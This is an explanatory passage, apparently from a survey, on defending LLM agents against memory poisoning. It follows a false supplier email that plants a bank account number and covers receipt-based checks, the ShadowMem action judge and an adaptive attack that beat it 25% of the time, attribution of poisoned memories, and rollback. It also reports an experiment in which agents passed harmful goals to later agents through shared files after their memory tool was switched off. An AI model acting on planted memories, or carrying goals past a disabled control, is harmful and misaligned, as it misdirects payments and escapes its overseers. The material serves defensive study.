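*Proof-of-Execution Memory* applies the idea to safety checks. Suppose an agent has a false memory that a colleague has already phoned Halden to confirm the new account, so it may skip the call. In the paper's design, as Lin and colleagues describe it, the agent can skip the check only if it finds a receipt that the trusted software wrote when the check took place. Since no call took place, there is no receipt, and the check is still required.

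Another design in the survey, TMA-NM, ties a memory's authority to its original source. An outsider's claim gains no authority when the agent summarises it or a trusted tool repeats it. The designer checked this rule in a formal model of limited size, and the rule works only if the software labels sources correctly.

Unlike every filter described above, these controls don't need to recognise false text to work. Most of the support for them comes from formal analysis or from reasoning about the design, not from trials in companies. They also don't stop a biased hotel recommendation, because a recommendation needs no approval.

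A related proposal from May 2026 puts a separate judge in front of every action. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, built ShadowMem, which keeps its own short record of security-relevant events during a task. At each step *t*, it computes

$$m_t=M(m_{t-1},s_{t-1}),\qquad d_t=J(a_t\mid m_t)$$

where $s_{t-1}$ is the previous step and $m_t$ is the updated record. The judge *J* then uses that record to make a decision $d_t$ to approve or reject the proposed action $a_t$. A small model with 4 billion parameters does both jobs.

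The record lets the judge catch harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps, such as finding a confidential file, looking up an outside contact and emailing the file. ShadowMem cut the success rate of such attacks from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of legitimate tasks. The percentages suggest a test of about 24 attacks, two of which succeeded despite ShadowMem. Against instructions spread over several tool results, the success rate fell from at least 92.9% to zero on all three agents tested.

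Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from the threats they cover, so these results are not direct evidence about it, but their hardest test suggests a problem. When they gave an attacker the judge's reasons, the contents of the shadow memory, and a strong coding agent to rewrite the attack, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%. In the example they describe, the attacker supplied an innocent explanation that nothing in the task could contradict. A false memory from an earlier session could provide such an explanation.

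### Removing a false memory and its descendants

Suppose an agent reads the false Halden email on 3 March and saves the account number in a note. On 10 March it includes the number in a summary of supplier payments, and on 18 March it turns a completed payment into a skill. A clerk reports the error on 20 April. If an administrator deletes only the original note, the summary and the skill still contain the number, and the agent may write a new note from either.

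Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026) with agents that learned new skills from old ones. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

Before deleting anything, the company has to find out which memories caused the wrong answer. *MemPoison* does this by removing memories and running the question again. For two memories *i* and *j*, it calculates

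$$\Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-\Delta_{ij}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much the answer changes without memory *i*, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much it changes without both. Let 1 mean that the wrong answer disappears and 0 that it stays. If the answer needs both memories, removing either one fixes it, and Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the two are copies of the same false note, removing one has no effect, and Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An administrator who tested memories only one at a time would wrongly clear both copies.

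In the benchmark, removing the planted text corrected 95.7% of the wrong answers that came from single memories and 88.9% of those that came from combinations of memories. However, the researchers already knew which entries to remove, and a company would not.

A company can do this work only if it started keeping records before the attack. It needs:

- **A log of writes**, with the time, the session, the exact text, the source, and every document and memory that the agent had in its context window.
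- **Old versions** of each memory that the agent edited, merged or deleted.
- **A log of reads**, which shows the sessions that used each memory.
- **A log of actions** outside the memory, such as payments, emails and changed files.
- **Regular snapshots**, meaning complete copies of the memory at a given time.

The agent must not be able to change these records, and neither should other programs that run under the user's account.

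With those records, the company has three ways to repair the memory, and each loses something different.

| Repair | What the company needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the last clean snapshot | The date of the first bad write | Loses every later memory |
| Delete the false memory and everything derived from it | A complete record of which memories came from which | Also deletes honest memories with the same ancestor |
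| Restore a clean snapshot, then replay later sessions without the email | Full session logs and an agent that behaves the same way each time | Slow, and hard to reproduce exactly |

In the Halden case, a snapshot from the night of 2 March would certainly be clean. But if the agent saves ten memories each working day, restoring that snapshot would lose about 340 memories. The survey describes ChronoMem, which restores whole snapshots, and another method that keeps memories with independent support and recomputes only the affected steps. The second method saved time and work, but some of the faults came back later.

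Deleting descendants does much less damage when the agent writes shorter notes about fewer things. LinEra, another system in the survey, treats everything the agent could see while writing a memory as one of that memory's sources. When the agent summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

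Restoring a snapshot may bring back a customer's data that the company has since deleted, or give someone access that a manager has since withdrawn. Lin and colleagues recommend applying the current deletions and permissions to the snapshot before the agent uses it.

The company also has to check outside the memory store. The survey cites an experiment by Das and colleagues (2026) in which some agents passed harmful goals to later agents through shared files after the researchers had switched off the memory tool. A rollback cannot recall an email or a payment, so the company would have to use the action log to find any payments to the false Halden account and ask the bank to recover the money.
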